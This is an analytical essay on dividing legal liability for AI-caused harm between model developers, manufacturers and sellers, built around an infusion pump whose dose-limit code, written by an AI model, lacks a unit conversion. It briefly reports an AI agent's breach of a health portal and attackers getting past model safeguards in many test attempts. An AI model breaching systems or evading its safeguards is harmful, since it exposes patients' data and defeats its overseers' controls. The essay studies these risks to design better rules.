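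The main objection is that safeguards in a model burden legitimate research. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to misuse a virus, so a model that refuses questions about one will sometimes refuse questions about the other. Screening interferes much less because it affects researchers only when they order DNA, and a person can resolve a false alarm by looking at the customer and the project. A model usually has only the request, so it cannot easily tell a vaccine researcher from somebody pretending to be one. Safeguards in models would also mostly burden people who obey the rules, since others could use open tools.

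This objection is convincing against broad refusals, which could make models useless for much of biology. It is weaker against controls on a few especially dangerous capabilities, if researchers can get access by verifying their identity. DNA suppliers already ask customers to verify theirs, and a university that has passed that check should not find one for model access much harder. Such controls cannot withdraw open models that have already been released, so they are most useful before a developer releases a new one.

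## Dividing duties along the chain

A developer can remove a flaw from its model, and a manufacturer can catch the same flaw in its product. Doing both may waste money, so a legislature has to decide which duties to give each of them.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists who study accident law usually start with the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) helped establish the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. They wanted courts to ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party needs to know about the danger, have enough control to reduce it, and have enough money for the threat of liability to matter.

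AI splits this knowledge and control between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain, so nobody has all the information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls the layer where a failure happened should be responsible for it. For the dose-limit routine, that would mainly be the pump maker, since nobody else can change the firmware. But the pump maker has no control over how the model tends to behave.

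*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several economic studies that found developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. This is plausible where one correction by a developer protects thousands of customers, but whether it holds depends on what those customers are already doing.

### A worked example

Suppose companies use one model to write code for 10,000 products, and each product has a 1% chance of containing a harmful flaw. In 9,900 ordinary products, such as websites, a flaw would cost €1,000. In the other 100, such as infusion pumps, it would cost €10 million. If nobody takes any precautions, the expected loss is

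9,900 × 0.01 × €1,000 + 100 × 0.01 × €10,000,000 = €10,099,000

The 100 critical products account for 99% of it.

The developer could spend €1 million on a fix that removes 30% of the flaws in every product, which would save about €3.03 million. A manufacturer could instead spend €50,000 on a check that removes 90% of the flaws in one product. The check would save €90,000 in a critical product but only €9 in an ordinary one.

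| Precaution | Cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10.10 million | €10.10 million |
| Model fix | €1 million | €7.07 million | €8.07 million |
| Check on the 100 critical products | €5 million | €1.10 million | €6.10 million |
| Model fix and check on critical products | €6 million | €0.77 million | €6.77 million |
| Check on all 10,000 products | €500 million | €1.01 million | €501.01 million |

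The cheapest plan is to check only the critical products. Once their manufacturers do this, fixing the model saves only about €0.33 million, a third of what it costs, although the fix looked well worth its cost when considered alone.

The last row shows why identifying the critical products matters. Each manufacturer knows what it makes, but the developer usually doesn't. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), similarly describes rules early in the chain as blunter. It adds that rules on particular uses can be more precise but may burden companies that lack the resources to comply.

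The result depends on the invented numbers. A fix that cost less than €330,000 would be worthwhile even after the checks, and training a model to convert units might well cost less than that. The €1 million fix would also pay for itself if about 325 of the products were critical instead of 100.

### When the checks miss the same flaws

The €0.33 million figure assumes that the fix removes 30% of the flaws that remain after the checks. The fix could remove many more if the checks have a common-cause failure, where they all miss the same kind of flaw, perhaps because the manufacturers used the same model to write their tests.

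Suppose the checks still catch 90% of the flaws, but the 10% they miss are all of one kind, and the model fix removes every flaw of that kind. The fix then prevents the remaining €1 million of losses in critical products and about €30,000 in ordinary ones, which together just cover its cost.

If this shared blind spot contains 20% of the flaws and the fix still removes all of them, the fix saves €2.03 million. Doing both is then the cheapest plan, at €6.07 million compared with €7.10 million for the checks alone. The developer should therefore concentrate on flaws that get past its customers' checks, but it can't know which flaws those are unless customers tell it.

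A shared flaw also concentrates the losses. If nobody checks for flaws and they occur independently, about one of the 100 critical products will have one. If instead all 100 have the same flaw or none does, there is a 1% chance of losing €1 billion at once. The average loss is €10 million either way, but a company or insurer that could pay for one accident may not be able to pay for 100.

### Why liability may not be enough

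A company that can't pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a startup with €3 million in assets makes one of the critical products. It can't lose more than it has, so a 1% chance of an accident costs it €30,000 on average. The check would prevent €90,000 in expected harm, but it would save the startup only €27,000 and cost €50,000, so the startup would skip it. Only a company with more than about €5.6 million to lose would choose to check.

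Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, who knows more about the risk, and administrative cost. The pump maker knows more about its pump than a regulator does, which favors liability. But a small manufacturer might go bankrupt, and the model's developer might escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the flaw. Those are good reasons to require some checks before the sale.

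Uncertainty about who is responsible can also weaken precautions. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where a court will later blame whichever one could have done so more cheaply. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom the court will blame. Each one's precautions also protect the other from liability, so both do too little. A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids this, because each party must obey the rule whether or not an accident happens. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator and ignore problems such as industry influence.

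A coding assistant could easily create this kind of confusion. The developer may expect manufacturers to test for unit errors, while manufacturers expect the model to convert units correctly. Ramakrishnan, who helped develop the case for company-based regulation, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for developers. A negligence rule makes careless companies pay, but it wouldn't fully remove the confusion, because whether a developer was careless can depend on what its customers check. In the worked example, a developer that refuses to make the €1 million fix looks careless if its customers check nothing, but reasonable if they check every critical product.

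A court can also hold several companies responsible, as in product liability. In 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law. In some discrimination cases, the new law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains.

Sharing the loss gives both companies a reason to prevent accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with nothing to lose will invest too little in prevention. But a court would need evidence about the model to divide the blame for a pump accident, and the patient would struggle to get that evidence.

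### How a weak rule can backfire

The worked example might suggest regulating manufacturers and leaving the developer alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses game theory to show how that could make products less safe. Its authors, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, model a developer that builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it for one market. The game has a fixed order:

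1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level of β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, and they share the revenue.

If either company expects to lose money, it can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version of the game, their profits are

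Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs. The squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it earned. The finished product's safety level is 0.5.

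The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, a level the companies already exceed. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to provide all 0.49. If the developer had done this without the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the developer would have lost half its revenue. Now the specialist must make up the difference, and it still earns just enough to stay in the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than before, and the developer earns more.

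| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. One just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, because final safety falls to that level. The paper proves that, with quadratic costs like these, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire in this sense, because the specialist must exceed the unregulated level to comply.

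In the table's last row, regulation makes the product safer and both companies richer because the law commits them both. They could not have reached this result with a simple promise, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed.

These results assume that customers recognize safety and pay for it, that the specialist obeys the rule, that the developer can predict how the specialist will respond, and that the developer takes a share of the finished product's revenue. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

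By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which a minimum safety level never reduces total investment in safety. In the model, one provider serves several competing companies and invests in safety before it negotiates its fees. Each additional batch of safety training data reduces accidents by less than the one before. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

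Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little, because it pays for the whole improvement but can charge customers for only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable makes little difference, since it can pass the cost on through its fees. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market or lead its customers not to use AI. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

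Backfiring therefore seems to be a risk of badly designed rules, not a reason to oppose regulating uses in general. It is also unlikely in the pump case, because the assistant's seller charges the pump maker for using the assistant but takes no share of pump sales, so it has little reason to change its model in response to a rule on pumps. The risk is greater where a developer and a hospital software company adapt a model together and share the revenue. Even so, both papers support putting some duty on the developer, because the market alone may not give it enough reason to invest.

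### What each company needs to tell the others

Companies can divide the work sensibly only if they share what they know. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must describe the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and training data. It must also give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which could reasonably include a tendency to leave out unit conversions.

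The developer would have little extra work if this duty also covered companies that only use a model to write safety-critical code, such as the pump maker, because much of the documentation already exists.

Duties can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes another system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

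If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a tool for setting doses, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider. The hospital must then meet the high-risk requirements once they apply, but it needs the original provider's help because it can't examine how the model was trained. Article 25 does not make the pump maker the assistant's provider, because asking an assistant to write code does not change the assistant's purpose.

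#### Modular safety cases

Safety engineers could also organize this information in a modular safety case, in which separate parts of the argument depend on one another. The version that McDermid and colleagues sketch has four modules:

- ethical questions, including whether the benefits justify the risks
- the safety of the whole system, including backups and human oversight
- the safety of a model trained for one purpose
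- the safety of the general model from which it came

The developer would supply the evidence for the last module. To make it useful to other engineers, McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, a method that uses standard words to prompt people to think of faults. For the dose-limit routine, "omission" might lead someone to ask whether the model left out a conversion, and "commission" whether it added a rounding step that nobody requested. The developer could list the errors its model tends to make under each word, and the pump maker could work out which would be dangerous in a pump.

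McDermid and colleagues present this as a subject for research. They also point to a wide gap between the two kinds of evidence. Safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while in published tests, attackers have got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. Engineers therefore can't rely on a developer's test results to prove that a pump is safe, but they can use them to decide where to look for problems.

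Their scheme has no module for model-written code, but a pump maker could add one. It would name the model and version, list the known errors, and give the test or proof that would catch each one. If the developer later discovered another error, the pump maker could see which parts of its safety argument needed revision.

#### Incident reports

Hospitals and manufacturers also need to pass information about accidents back to the developer. EU medical device law requires the pump maker to report a death to a national authority within 10 days of learning of it. Nobody has to send that report to the developer, whose own duty to report starts only when it suspects a link to its model.

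Even a developer that knows about an incident may not report it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes limits and legal uncertainty in the EU's reporting rules. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's June breach of an Australian health portal.

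Medical authorities could improve accident reports simply by asking manufacturers whether a model wrote the code involved and, if so, which one. They could send that part of the report to the model's developer, without any information about the patient. The developer would then be responsible for looking for a pattern and warning other customers. In the worked example, these reports would show the developer which flaws the checks had missed.

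### How contracts divide the loss

The pump maker's contract with the assistant's seller may do more than any of these rules to determine who finally pays. Sellers of business software usually don't promise that its output is correct, and they usually cap their liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the pump maker pays €30,000 a year for the assistant and has to pay an injured patient €3 million, such a cap would let it recover at most 1% of that loss from the seller.

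AI companies have accepted more risk over copyright. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised, subject to conditions, to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over output from its AI products. The least-cost principle partly supports this difference. A seller can influence the risk of copying through its choice of training data and filters, but it knows little about the pump or how nurses use it.

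A low cap on the seller's liability is harder to justify when the seller already knows about a flaw. A seller that has found that its model often leaves out unit conversions can warn every customer at almost no cost, but the cap removes much of its financial reason to do so. A fairer contract would keep the cap for unknown errors and lift it for errors that the seller knew about and did not disclose. A small pump maker probably couldn't negotiate such a term, so a legislature or a large group of buyers might have to insist on it.

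None of this binds the patient, who never signed the contract. The Product Liability Directive prevents a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. But it lets a manufacturer agree not to pursue a small software supplier for the supplier's share of the compensation. For a large AI seller, the effect of a cap depends on national law.

### The pump under each regime

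The table compares how the different rules and methods would treat the original infusion pump, whose dose-limit routine lacks a unit conversion.

| Regime | Trigger | Who bears the duty | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training compute above 10²⁶, plus high revenue for the main duties | Model developer | Catastrophic risks from weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control | The unit error, even after a death |
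| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Training compute above 10²⁵, or a Commission decision | Model provider | Possibly the death, if the provider suspects a link to its model | The error before anyone is hurt, and most small models |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Intended purpose of an AI system | Provider and deployer of that system | A trained network in the pump that sets dose limits | The fixed routine, and probably the assistant that wrote it |
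| Medical device law and IEC 62304 | Sale of a medical device | Pump maker | The unit error, if the maker tests for entries in the wrong unit | The same error in other companies' pumps |
| Product Liability Directive | Injury from a defective product | Pump maker, and the assistant's seller if the assistant was defective | The patient's injury, through compensation | The model's habit, and the cost of a recall |
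| Proof of the compiled routine | The maker's choice, or a regulator's condition | Pump maker | Any permitted dose above the limit, in either unit | Wrong limits in the table, and faults in hardware or other software |
| Provenance records | The maker's choice | Pump maker | Which pumps contain code from a particular model | Whether that code is wrong |
| Contract with the assistant's seller | Breach of a promise in the contract | Usually the seller, up to a cap | Part of the pump maker's loss | Most of a large loss, and any warning to other customers |
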